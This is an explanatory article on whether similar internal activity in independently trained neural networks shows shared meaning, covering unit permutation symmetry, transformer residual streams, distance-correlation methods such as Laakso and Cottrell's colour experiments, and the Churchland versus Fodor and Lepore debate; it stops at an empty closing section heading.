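# Comparing meaning across independently trained neural networks: does similar activity show shared meaning?

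## Why two networks cannot be compared neuron by neuron

Comparing meaning across neural networks means using the internal activity of two networks to tell whether they represent the same things. The problem arises because two networks trained separately, from different random starting points, can do the same job about equally well with quite different internal numbers. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience can measure how similar the internal activity of two such networks is. Philosophers have disputed since the 1990s how such similarity relates to meaning. Paul Churchland held that similar patterns of activity can make concepts similar. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that meanings can be similar only if some meanings are identical.

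### Units, layers and activation space

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing elements called units, or neurons. Each connection between units has a number called its weight. As Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed "activation function" to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are good, and nobody decides in advance what any particular unit is for.

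A toy network scores how suitable a thing is as a pet. Its inputs are the thing's furriness and size, each a number from 0 to 3. It has one hidden layer with two units. Unit 1 computes twice the furriness minus the size, and unit 2 computes twice the size minus the furriness. If the result is negative, the unit outputs 0 instead. The pet score is twice unit 1's output minus unit 2's output. A cat, with furriness 3 and size 1, produces 5 at unit 1 and 0 at unit 2, for a score of 10.

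The pair (5, 0) is the cat's activation vector, which lists how strongly each unit at one place in the network responds to one input. With one axis per unit, these vectors become points in an activation space, which has two dimensions here and hundreds or thousands in a working network. A dog (furriness 3, size 2) is at (4, 1) and a truck (furriness 0, size 3) is at (0, 6). The cat is 1.4 from the dog and 7.8 from the truck. The pattern of distances among the points is the network's representational geometry for the three inputs.

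### Why the coordinates do not carry over

Now swap the two hidden units, moving each one's incoming and outgoing weights along with it.

| Input | Original network | Units swapped | Pet score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | 10 |
| Dog | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | 7 |
| Truck | (0, 6) | (6, 0) | −6 |

The two networks behave identically on every possible input. But if their coordinates are compared directly, the original network's cat is 7.1 away from the swapped network's cat and only 1 away from the swapped network's truck. The distances between items within one network are exactly the same as those within the other.

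Nothing here depends on the toy. A network with one hidden layer computes a sum over its units,

$$\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where $x$ is the input, $w_j$ and $a_j$ are the incoming and outgoing weights of unit $j$, $b_j$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the activation function. A sum comes out the same in any order, which is how *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out the point. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, trace the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. The number of equivalent orderings is large: *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) puts it at no less than the product of the factorials of the layer widths. One layer of ten units allows 3,628,800 orderings, and two such layers allow about 13 trillion. Since training begins from random weights, there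 is no reason for the seventeenth unit of one network to have anything to do with the seventeenth unit of another.

Rescaling units, unlike reordering them, can change the distances between representations. Doubling the incoming weights of unit 1 in the toy network and halving its outgoing weight leaves every pet score the same, but moves the cat to (10, 0) and the dog to (8, 1). The distance from cat to dog grows from 1.4 to 2.2 and the distance from cat to truck from 7.8 to 11.7, so the arrangement changes in shape as well as size. This works for any activation function whose output doubles whenever its input doubles, as the toy network's does. So even knowing a network's output for every possible input would not be enough to determine its representational geometry.

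The swap shows that two networks can do the same thing without matching unit by unit. It does not show that two independently trained networks, which start from separate random weights, are the same network with its units reordered. Zhao and colleagues report a result close to this for networks that use tanh, a common activation function. Under known conditions, two such networks that compute exactly the same function differ only in the order of their units and in some flipped signs. But separately trained networks seldom compute exactly the same function, so there may be no reordering that makes them match. A researcher can then hope only for a partial match.

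The two networks often have different numbers of units as well. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) describes two language models, one with 24 layers and 1,792 numbers in each activation vector, the other with 32 layers and 2,048. Because the vectors differ in length, one cannot be subtracted from the other. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) represent each network's activity as a table with a row for every input and a column for every unit. If both networks receive the same inputs, the rows of the two tables correspond, but the columns do not, and one table may have more columns than the other.

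### The anatomy of a transformer

Most of the networks in the current dispute are language models, and nearly all of those use a design called the transformer. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, which is the same wherever that token appears, and then revises the vector layer by layer. In each layer, attention brings in information from other token positions, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately.

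Neither part overwrites the vector. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{old}} + F(x_{\text{old}}).$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel between all the layers, with a few hundred dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The terminology is loose, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists "hidden state" and "activation vector" as other names for it.

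There is one such vector per token position per layer. GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) has 96 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 960 vectors. These vectors also depend on context. The token "bank" starts from the same vector after "she rowed to the" as after "she paid it in at the", but attention soon makes the two differ. Unlike the toy network, which had one obvious place to look for its response to a cat, a language model has no single place to look for its concept of a bank. Anyone comparing two models must therefore pick an observation point in each. Some recent designs, such as those in *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), complicate this choice further by keeping several parallel streams, typically up to four, instead of one.

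The residual stream changes the swapping argument too. Because a layer adds its output to its own input, the fifth number in the vector before the layer lines up with the fifth number after it, so one cannot shuffle the numbers at one layer alone. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) counts residual connections among the designs that break the interchangeability of hidden units for this kind of reason. But one can still change the whole stream at once. Elhage and colleagues point out that, setting aside some details of normalisation, one could rotate the entire stream, and every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. After the rotation, a single axis in the old model may correspond to a mixture of many axes in the new one.

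### Content and vehicle

All of this concerns numbers, and what they mean, if anything, is a separate question. Philosophers of mind distinguish the content of a state, which is what it represents, from its vehicle, which is whatever carries that content, such as ink on a page, a pattern of firing neurons, or an activation vector. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction, which it credits to Susan Hurley, to activity that researchers move from one language model into another.

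Words show that content and vehicle can vary independently. English "snow" and French "neige" are different vehicles with the same content. The letters g-i-f-t are one vehicle with two contents, a present in English and poison in German. A comparison of activation vectors is always a comparison of vehicles, and the dispute is over what it can show about their contents.

It also matters whether the aim is to show that meanings are the same or only similar. Sameness is all or nothing, and it is transitive, so if one word means the same as a second, and the second means the same as a third, the first and third also mean the same. Similarity comes in degrees and isn't transitive. In a long row of paint chips, each may look just like its neighbour even though the row runs from red to yellow. A similarity score of 0.8 is therefore hard to use as evidence of sameness without a justified cut-off.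 It seems better suited to showing similarity of meaning, but only if more similar activity goes with more similar meaning.

### Meaning holism

Many philosophers who settle for similarity of meaning do so because they accept some form of meaning holism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) defines this as the view that the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another, so changing one changes the rest. Atomists hold that each word has its meaning independently. Molecularists take a middle position, on which a word's meaning depends on those of a few others, as "kill" perhaps depends on "cause" and "die".

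One argument for holism starts from the idea that a word's meaning lies in the inferences people draw with it. These inferences link "squirrel" to "animal", "animal" to "koala" and "koala" to "Australia", and it is hard to find a principled reason to end the chain at any particular word.

If every belief bears on every meaning, meanings are unstable, and two people mean the same thing by a word only when they agree about everything. A woman who learns that there are four elephants in the Seattle zoo would then mean something different by "elephant". Two people who disagree about whether dogs make good pets would not be disputing the same claim, because each would mean something different by "dog". One of the responses described in *Holism* (Block, 1998) is to treat meanings as more or less similar instead of asking whether they are the same or different.

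The same problem applies to independently trained networks. Their weights differ throughout, so the relations among their internal states will also differ at least slightly throughout, and under strict holism no state of one network means exactly what any state of the other means. Saying that the meanings are merely similar leads to circular reasoning. If we say that two people mean nearly the same thing by "cat" because both believe that cats are mammals, we assume that they mean the same thing by "mammal", which a holist may not assume. Similarly, to say that the state for "cat" lies near the state for "dog" in both networks, we must first know which state in each network is the one for "dog". This can't be determined from the coordinates, so researchers match the states by giving both networks the same input, but whether a shared input is enough to identify a shared content is debatable.

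Someone can think that relations matter to meaning without accepting holism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes a change in what determines a meaning from a change in the meaning itself. Holism follows only if every change in what determines a meaning also changes the meaning. If many slightly different arrangements can produce the same meaning, two networks with different geometries might still match exactly in meaning.

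### The four choices behind a comparison

Researchers can compare networks using properties that do not depend on matching coordinates. In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared monkey and human brains using electrode recordings from the monkey and brain scans from people, which had no coordinates in common. For each species, they tabulated how far apart the responses to different images were, then compared the two tables. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses this work to illustrate a general scheme with five components: the data, the systems, the measurements, the embeddings extracted from the measurements, and the function that turns the embeddings into a score. When the two networks are given, the other four components still have to be chosen, and those choices bear on meaning.

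1. The inputs. A set of animal photographs can show nothing about how two networks treat legal terms.
2. The observation point in each network, which in a transformer means a layer, a component, a token position and a surrounding context.
3. The pairing of readings. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) distinguishes comparisons in which researchers know which reading in one network goes with which in the other from comparisons in which they have only two unlabelled clouds of points.
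4. The score, that is, the formula that turns the paired readings into a number.

How similar two networks appear can depend heavily on which layers are compared. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) trained 30 small two-layer transformers from different random starts on strings from an artificial grammar resembling Python. They compared all 435 pairs using CKA, which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. On the same strings, the pairs averaged 0.26 at the attention layers and 0.54 at the MLP layers. Each figure describes only the layers compared, not the networks as a whole, so a score of 0.54 cannot be interpreted without knowing which layers it came from.

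Even if the choices are sensible and the score is high, alignment between models does not by itself justify conclusions about what the models represent, according to Landau and Keren (2026) in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. That leaves open what else must be true for a high score to count as evidence that two networks' states have the same, or nearly the same, meaning.

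## The case that similar distances mean similar content

Paul Churchland gave the best-developed argument that similar activity can amount to similar meaning. From about 1986 he built much of his philosophy of mind on artificial neural networks (*Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, Blog of the APA, 2026). In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989) he treated a network's concepts as regions of its activation space. Fodor and Lepore called this view state-space semantics.

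### Concepts as regions around prototypes

Churchland illustrated the idea with a face-recognition network that the computer scientist Garrison Cottrell developed. According to Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, the inputs were the grey levels of the 4,096 pixels in a small photograph, and the outputs indicated whether the picture showed a face, whether the person was male or female, and who it was. The training set had 64 photographs of 11 people and 13 pictures of other things. After training, the network identified the same people in new photographs 98% of the time, and correctly classified the sex of people not in the training set about 80% of the time.

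The activation vectors for faces ended up in one region of the space and those for everything else in another, although nobody had specified how the hidden layer should arrange the pictures. The face region had a male part and a female part. On Churchland's view, the face region is the network's concept of a face. The prototype, the point for the most typical face, lies near the middle of the region, and a researcher can find it by averaging the vectors of all the faces. The vector for an odd-looking face lies further out, and a picture whose vector lies outside the region does not count as a face.

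Points that lie closer together then have more similar content. If people see orange as closer to red than to blue, the point for orange should lie closer to the point for red than to the point for blue. In *Brainwork*, a review of Churchland's book, McCauley (1993) counts this treatment of colour among the book's successes.

Several findings in psychology support this view. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, as we would expect if the robin's vector is closer to the prototype. They also recognise the word "nurse" faster just after seeing "doctor" than after seeing an unrelated word, an effect known as priming. Nearness in activation space could explain this, because the first word leaves the system close to the state the second will produce. Finally, people largely agree about which things are alike, even though no two brains have the same connections. According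 to McCauley, Churchland's explanation is that people with different connections and histories still divide up their activation spaces in much the same way.

The first two effects occur within a single mind, where there is only one space and its distances need no further interpretation. Agreement between people is harder to explain, because it requires comparing regions in two spaces. Churchland also noted that two systems with almost identical regions may still learn differently from the next example, because learning changes the weights, and their weights may be quite different. So the regions predict how people will respond in the short run but not how their concepts will change.

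### The demand for a shared space

In Churchland's early examples, each axis had a meaning. In his colour space, for instance, each axis stood for a band of wavelengths, and a colour's position along the axes determined its content. Two people would have the same colour concept only if their points lay at the same place on the same axes.

Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that two concepts can have similar positions only if they are in the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions have the same meanings. A theory that replaces sameness of meaning with similarity would therefore still have to presuppose sameness of meaning for the dimensions.

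The objection is strong for separately trained neural networks, whose units do not pair up. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) restated the challenge in these terms and then answered it. They accepted that what a point represents depends on its relations to other points, but argued that those relations can be compared across two spaces.

They reasoned that if nearness is what captures content, the axes do not matter in themselves and need not be matched. They proposed that points in two spaces represent the same thing "just in case they conform to the same set of distance relations".

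### Comparing distances instead of coordinates

To turn this into a measurement, Laakso and Cottrell gave both networks the same $m$ inputs and recorded the activation vector that each input produced at the hidden layer. They labelled every vector with the input that had caused it. Within each network they then computed the straight-line distance between every pair of vectors, which gives a list of $m(m-1)/2$ distances. The labels allow the two lists to run in the same order, so that the distance from red to orange in one network stands beside the distance from red to orange in the other. The last step is to correlate the lists:

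$$r = \frac{\sum (d_{ij}-\bar d)(e_{ij}-\bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum (d_{ij}-\bar d)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum (e_{ij}-\bar e)^2}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ in the first network, $e_{ij}$ is their distance in the second, the bars mark averages, and the sums run over all pairs of inputs. The result is 1 if plotting one list of distances against the other gives a rising straight line, and about 0 if the two lists are unrelated.

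Three colours are enough to illustrate this. Suppose network A has two hidden units and represents red as (0, 0), orange as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 3). Network B has three hidden units and represents the same colours, in the same order, as (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 3) and (7, 1, 1). Network C has two hidden units and represents them as (0, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0).

| Pair | Network A | Network B | Network C |
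|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Red and blue | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Orange and blue | 3.16 | 6.32 | 1 |
| Correlation with A | 1 | 1 | −0.07 |

Every distance in B is double the corresponding distance in A, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is exactly 1, although the networks have different numbers of units. C has the same number of units as A and puts red at the same coordinates, but it puts orange next to blue, and its distances are almost uncorrelated with A's.

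Sliding, rotating or reflecting a whole set of points doesn't change the distances between them, and changing the overall scale doesn't affect the correlation. Swapping two hidden units is a reflection, so the two versions of the pet network get a perfect score even though their coordinates looked very different.

A perfect score does not guarantee the same relative distances, because correlation also ignores a constant added to every distance. A network with distances of 2, 4 and 4.16 would score 1 against network A, even though blue is twice as far from red as orange is in that network and three times as far in network A.

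In a fuller paper in 2000, Laakso and Cottrell compared the order of the distances instead of their sizes. They ranked the pairs of samples from closest to furthest apart in each network, then compared the rankings with a statistic that runs from −1 to +1, as Shea (2003) explains in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*. The rankings for networks A and B are identical, but in C orange and blue are the closest pair instead of the furthest apart. Ranking tolerates more distortion than the original method because a space can stretch unevenly and still keep its pairs in the same order.

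The distance correlation method of comparing networks came a decade before Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared monkey and human brains in a similar way. Neuroscientists now call the approach representational similarity analysis. It has many alternatives, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* names a version of centered kernel alignment (CKA) as the usual choice in machine learning.

### Two experiments with colour

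Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. An instrument had measured each sample's colour at 61 wavelengths across the visible spectrum. From these data they made four encodings, which they compared to the sense organs of different species:

- The "real" encoding used 12 of the readings, as numbers between 0 and 1.
- The "binary" encoding wrote the same 12 readings as 96 zeros and ones.
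- The "gaussian" encoding spread each of the 12 readings over five input units, as a bump centred on its value.
- The "sequential" encoding had no readings in it, only the three digits of the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627.

The last encoding can work only because the list was in order of colour, with 115 reds first, then 120 yellows and so on. A network could learn that low numbers go with "red" without receiving any information about light.

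Five networks were trained on each encoding, all with three hidden units but different random starting weights. The 627 samples give 196,251 pairwise distances per network. These distances always correlated above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding. They also correlated between networks with different encodings, at above 0.8 among the binary, Gaussian and real groups and somewhat lower between these groups and the sequential networks.

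The second experiment varied the size of the hidden layer from 1 to 10 units, using the real encoding (now with all 61 readings) and a variant of the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units did not learn the task. Those with 3 to 10 units agreed closely within each encoding, with a mean correlation of 0.934 for both. Ten more networks per encoding, each with five hidden units and its own random starting weights, agreed about as well, with mean correlations of 0.929 for the real encoding and 0.944 for the sequential one.

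These results answer one part of the challenge by showing that networks with different numbers of units, and no known pairing between the units, can arrange the same samples in nearly the same pattern, and that a single number can measure how similar the patterns are. The shared pattern did not simply come from the inputs. In the second experiment, the hidden layers correlated only weakly with the inputs, at 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential encoding, so training had rearranged the samples in much the same way each time.

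The evidence about different "species" is much weaker. Laakso and Cottrell had expected the four encodings to arrange the samples differently before any training, but found that three of them did not. The real and gaussian inputs correlated at nearly 1, and the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. Because the real and gaussian networks started with almost the same arrangement, their similarity after training is little evidence that learning can overcome a difference in the senses. The binary networks are better evidence, because their correlations rose from about 0.6 at the input to above 0.8 at the hidden layer.

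Only the sequential encoding, whose inputs were almost uncorrelated with the others, is a proper test. In the second experiment, networks trained on it correlated only about 0.3 with networks trained on the real encoding. Laakso and Cottrell thought the most likely reason was shorter training, which could run for 10,000 passes through the data in the first experiment but could stop soon after 500 in the second. They may be right, but they don't report a longer run to check this.

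It's not obvious which result would support Churchland's view. Both groups of networks learned to apply the same five colour words to the same samples, so if distances fix content, a score of 0.3 suggests that networks can use "red" in the same way while differing a lot in content. But a network that receives only catalogue numbers as input arguably has no concept of red. In that case the low score is correct, and the higher scores in the first experiment are the problem for his view.

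Some of the correlation also comes from the networks' shared labels. About a fifth of the 196,251 pairs consist of two samples of the same colour. Any network that does the task well is likely to group the samples of each colour together, away from the other colours, which makes the distances within these pairs short. This contributes to the correlation however each network arranges the five colours relative to one another. Churchland's claim was also about that arrangement. For example, red should lie nearer to purple than to green if it resembles purple more.

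Townsend extended the method to compare these relations directly and trained many new networks for the comparison. The colour networks developed consistent arrangements that matched human colour judgements. With faces, the relations between categories varied from one network to another, and sometimes reflected artificial relations rather than resemblances people would recognise. Networks could also classify faces accurately without the common arrangement. Training on the same task may therefore produce similar geometry, but evidence from colour alone can't establish how often it does.

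### Churchland's reply of 1998

Churchland was far less guarded. His 1998 paper *Conceptual Similarity across Sensory and Neural Diversity* is subtitled "The Fodor/Lepore Challenge Answered". In a passage that Fodor and Lepore (1999) quote in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, he called Laakso and Cottrell's work a "decisive answer". He wrote that the measures could work despite even extensive differences between networks in their connections, sensory inputs and number of neurons.

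Churchland argued that networks can be compared even when they have different numbers of neurons. This difference might seem the hardest obstacle to comparison, since it is unclear what it would mean for a position in a ten-dimensional space to match one in a three-dimensional space. His argument treats the prototype points in each network's activation space as the corners of a solid. If the two solids have the same shape, each lies within a flat subspace that has only the dimensions needed to contain it. These subspaces have the same number of dimensions even if the full spaces do not, so the solids can be compared there.

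In the three-colour example, network B has three units, but all three of its points have 1 as their second coordinate, so they lie on a plane in three-dimensional space. The first and third coordinates give their positions on that plane, with red at (1, 1), orange at (1, 3) and blue at (7, 1). Subtracting 1 from each coordinate and halving the result gives (0, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 0). Swapping the two axes then gives exactly the points of network A, so both networks' points form a triangle of the same shape, with B's twice as large and facing another way.

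In this example the sheet lines up with two of B's units, but Churchland's argument doesn't require that, because the subspace may have any orientation. It could slant across all the axes, with every unit contributing to every direction within it. A researcher could then find the matching shape without finding any unit in one network that corresponded to a unit in the other.

Three points always lie on a plane, so the example makes the problem look easier than it is. With more prototypes, a smaller network may be unable to hold the same shape. Five points that are all equally far apart need four dimensions. A network with ten hidden units can represent them, but one with three must place some points closer together than others. The mean correlation of 0.934 across networks with 3 to 10 units suggests that this mattered little for the five colours. The match is still only approximate, though,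 and the argument as Churchland states it covers only solids of the same shape. Fodor and Lepore made the more basic objection that the dimensions of these spaces are neurons, not meanings.

The 1998 paper also changed the theory so that the axes no longer helped fix content. In a sentence that Shea quotes, Churchland held that a point gets its content from its position relative to all the other contentful points in the space and from its causal relations to stable, objective features of the environment.

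The second condition is needed because a network that sorted three smells could arrange them at distances of 1, 3 and 3.16. Its triangle would match network A's perfectly, but nobody would conclude that it was representing red, orange and blue. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem by labeling each point with the input that caused it and comparing only points with the same label. The labels establish the causal link to the world before any distances are measured. The correlation then measures how similarly two networks arrange the things they both respond to.

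Shea draws a more modest conclusion from the work than Churchland did. He points out that Laakso and Cottrell only compared networks that give the same outputs for the same samples. He argues that if such networks group their activation vectors into clusters, a high similarity score indicates that the clusters have the same contents, but a low score doesn't indicate that the contents differ, because two networks might have clusters for the same five colours and place them differently. On his account, distances help to identify the clusters, which are the vehicles of content, but the arrangement of the clusters isn't part of what they mean.

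Shea and Churchland would disagree about two of Townsend's face networks if the networks identified the same people equally well but placed those people differently relative to one another. On Shea's view, the networks can still have the same contents. On Churchland's, their concepts of those people must differ to some degree, because relative position partly determines a concept's content.

Churchland continued to work on what *Neurosemantics* (Churchland, 2009) describes as the problem of pairing one person's concepts with another's in a way that preserves meaning. In his later book *Plato's Camera*, he called his position domain-portrayal semantics. According to *Harper's Fishing Nets*, a review of that book, he held that the brain learns high-dimensional maps of objective domains of features. If concepts form such a map, the distances between them have to correspond to relations among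 the things in the world that the map portrays, as well as being similar from one mind to the next.

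## The case that similar activity is not similar meaning

*All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore's 1999 reply to Churchland's 1998 paper, concedes nothing and makes two objections. The first is that similarity of meaning, even if someone could define it, could not serve the purposes for which philosophers want sameness of meaning. The second is that Churchland has not defined it, because Laakso and Cottrell's method measures how similar the states of two networks are without establishing how similar their meanings are. Someone could accept either objection and reject the other, for instance by thinking that similarity of meaning is useful but doubting that distances between activation vectors measure it.

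### The work that sameness of meaning does

Fodor and Lepore begin by asking what use a notion of similar meaning would have. They list four purposes that theories of meaning have traditionally served and consider whether similarity of meaning could serve each one.

A theory of meaning should settle when a sentence is true. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead, and theorists usually get this result by assigning the man to "Nixon" and the property of being dead to "is dead". If a theorist instead assigned "is dead" a range of properties similar to being dead, the range would presumably include being comatose on one's deathbed, so the sentence would be true of a man who is still alive. Calling the sentence roughly true if Nixon is in a state similar to death wouldn't solve the problem, because similarity doesn't guarantee even rough truth. For example, it isn't even roughly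 true that dogs are cats, although dogs are similar to cats.

The meaning of a sentence also has to depend in a regular way on the meanings of its words, or nobody could understand a sentence they had never heard before. Philosophers call this compositionality. For example, "brown" contributes the same thing to "brown dog" as to "brown cat". Fodor and Lepore argue that similarity of meaning, unlike sameness, is not preserved when words are combined this way. "Cat" is similar in meaning to "leopard" in "the leopard is on the mat", since cats and leopards are both felines. "Leopard" is similar in meaning to "explosion" in "the explosion caused a lot of damage", since leopards and explosions are both dangerous. Yet "cat" is not similar to any part of the sentence about the explosion.

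This example is weaker against Churchland than it looks. It depends on switching from one kind of likeness to another, whereas distance in an activation space is a single measure. If the point for leopard is 1 unit from the point for cat and 1 unit from the point for explosion, then cat and explosion can't be more than 2 units apart. Small differences also stay small if words combine by adding their vectors, because replacing "dog" with a point 1 unit away also moves "brown dog" by 1 unit.

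Addition is too crude for language, though, because it gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same vector, and a more complicated rule may magnify small differences. Answering the objection therefore requires a way of combining meanings that respects word order and keeps similar meanings similar. Shea, who defends a version of Churchland's theory, concedes that simple networks like those in the colour experiments are not fully compositional. Language models now handle word order without trouble, so they must combine words in a more capable way than addition, but that alone doesn't show that they keep similar meanings similar.

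Whether similarity is enough for translation depends on the argument about compositionality, even though a good translation only has to be close. A language has infinitely many sentences, so a translator can't list a translation for each and has to work from a finite dictionary and rules for building sentences. If combining words does not preserve similarity, close translations of the words may not produce a close translation of the sentence.

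Finally, people explain what others do by what they want and believe. A woman who wants a diamond and believes she can get one only from a jeweller will go to a jeweller, other things being equal. The explanation works because she wants the same thing she thinks the jeweller has. If she thinks the jeweller has only "zerkons", Fodor and Lepore's word for imitation diamonds, she may well stay at home, even though zerkons are made to be similar to diamonds. Likewise, two landscapes that differ only in that one contains a hungry tiger are very similar, but a fair part of a mind's purpose is to react to them differently.

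### Similar in what respect?

Fodor and Lepore trace these failures to the difference between identity and similarity. Identical things are identical without qualification, but if two things are merely similar, "there is always a respect in which x and y are similar". For example, diamonds and zircons look alike but differ in price, and whether looks or price matters depends on what the buyer wants.

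The same problem arises inside a network. The pet network described earlier computes its score as twice unit 1's output minus unit 2's output. The points (2, 0) and (3, 0) are 1 apart and score 4 and 6, while (2, 0) and (3, 2) are about 2.2 apart and both score 4. So (3, 0) is closer to (2, 0), even though (3, 2) has the same effect on the score as (2, 0). Shea noticed that the same distance can matter a great deal in one part of a space and hardly at all in another. He suggested measuring distances by the difference they make to the next layer, which Laakso and Cottrell's method does not do.

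Fodor and Lepore's criticism has more force if a theorist has to choose between similarity and identity. Shea denies that this choice is necessary, because identity would be the limiting case on Laakso and Cottrell's measure, a perfect score. A holist can say what sameness of meaning would be, accept that it never occurs in practice, and use similarity for the cases that do occur. This answers the charge that similarity makes no sense without identity. It helps less with the four jobs, because they arise in those ordinary cases, where meanings are only similar. For example, "Nixon is dead" has to be true under the right conditions when an actual speaker says it.

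Fodor and Lepore guessed that none of this would persuade Churchland, who would reply that he meant to replace both the old notion of meaning and the list of things it was supposed to explain. They thought it unwise to exchange the main problems about meaning for new ones that nobody could yet name. But some of the new problems can be named, such as explaining priming and people's judgements that robins are better examples of birds than penguins are. Both effects come in degrees, and sameness of meaning doesn't help explain either. Graded similarity may explain such effects well and still be unsuitable for explaining truth and action.

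### Choosing the dimensions and giving them meaning

In the rest of their paper, Fodor and Lepore grant that similarity of meaning would be worth having and ask whether Churchland has found it. They have in mind a space whose axes stand for properties. In Churchland's example of a space for faces, a face's position on one axis might represent the width of its nose. Distances in such a space can predict which faces people find alike, but only with the right axes. The predictions fail if the axis for nose width is replaced with one for the weight of the face's owner.

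It is hard to say what makes one set of axes the right one. An apple might have a position in a space of colours, because typical apples are red, but red might equally have a position in a space of fruits, because a typical red is the red of apples. Older theories that defined words by lists of features had the same trouble deciding whether to define "mother" in terms of "parent" or the other way round. Adding more axes doesn't help, because a concept's position explains how it relates to the axes, but not how the axes relate to each other. If every concept had its own axis, their positions would explain nothing. Fodor and Lepore suspected that Churchland was untroubled by this because he implicitly assumed that every axis stands for something the senses detect, which they regard as a return to a deeply implausible empiricism.

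The axes also need a source of meaning. If an apple's position on the red axis is part of what "apple" means, then "red" can't get its meaning from its relation to apples without circularity. Placing red in a further space raises the same problem for that space's axes. Fodor and Lepore took Churchland's solution to be that causal links to the world give the axes their meaning, and they didn't object to that. But if a causal link to red things is enough to make a state mean red, they asked, why isn't a causal link to dogs enough to make a state mean dog? If it is, positions in the space aren't needed to explain meaning.

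The worry about choosing axes doesn't apply to methods like Laakso and Cottrell's, which don't need the axes to mean anything. But Churchland gave his critics reason to think that the axes mattered. Shea notes that in the 1998 paper Churchland said he stood by his earlier replies, and that in 2002 he and Patricia Churchland still wrote as if each neuron supplied a dimension of the representation.

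The causal question still applies, but to the points rather than the axes, because Laakso and Cottrell had to label each point with the sample that caused it. Tiffany (1999), in *Semantics San Diego Style*, concluded that Churchland's geometry only sorts the vehicles of content. According to Shea, Tiffany thought that even this sorting requires a prior theory of content, because the points must be labelled before they can be compared.

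Shea replies that serial numbers would be enough as labels. A researcher has to know which vector in each network came from sample 17, but doesn't have to know that sample 17 is red. He is right that the comparison can be calculated this way. But a shared serial number shows only that two vectors have the same cause, and we need a theory of content to tell whether states with the same cause have the same meaning. Shea's own theory takes the meanings of the network's outputs as given.

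### Nebraska and the dog breeder

Two people's concept spaces may have different axes. For example, one person may think Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while the other has never heard of Guadalajara. Only the first person's space has an axis for nearness to Guadalajara. Fodor and Lepore ask how many such differences there can be before the two people no longer have similar concepts of Nebraska. They hold that similarity between concepts in spaces with different axes is undefined. Even people with the same axes may weight them differently. One may think philosophers need to be well read and engineers don't, while another thinks the reverse.

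This is out of date as a claim about what can be measured, because Laakso and Cottrell's correlation gives a definite number when comparing a network with three hidden units to one with ten. But the example raises another problem, which does not depend on axes. Much of what a person believes about Nebraska reflects their own history and seems to have little to do with what "Nebraska" means. In 1996, Fodor and Lepore called this the problem of collateral information.

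Calvo Garzón (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, raised this problem for the distance method. The colour networks had different encodings and different numbers of units, but they all learned from the same samples. A dog breeder and someone who has met only a few dogs have learned from very different samples, although both can recognise a dog.

Calvo Garzón's example is a network that learns to add two numbers, each from 0.0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, which gives 36 possible pairs. He says five well-spread pairs are enough for a network to learn the whole function, but a network whose examples mostly have sums between 0.2 and 0.4 needs many more. He expected networks with such different training to arrange their points differently, and so to score low on similarity despite mastering the same task. Calvo Garzón returned to the problem in *Connectionist Semantics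 and the Collateral Information Challenge* (2003).

The thesis reports no simulation that tests the prediction, and the adding network doesn't make it especially likely. Poor examples may slow learning without changing the arrangement a network eventually reaches. A researcher could check this by giving both trained networks all 36 pairs. Cottrell told Calvo Garzón that he and Laakso had never intended the colour experiments to address collateral information.

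Whatever such a test showed, a harder problem would remain, because the distance that the point for "dog" moves doesn't show whether a person has changed what they mean by the word or changed an opinion about dogs. To separate the two, Churchland would need the analytic–synthetic distinction between truths that hold by meaning alone, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and ordinary truths of fact. He rejects that distinction, as do Fodor and Lepore. He could accept that the breeder and the novice mean slightly different things by "dog", but then their disagreements about dogs would partly be differences in what they mean by the word, which is a long-standing problem for holism.

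### How an added dimension can undo a match

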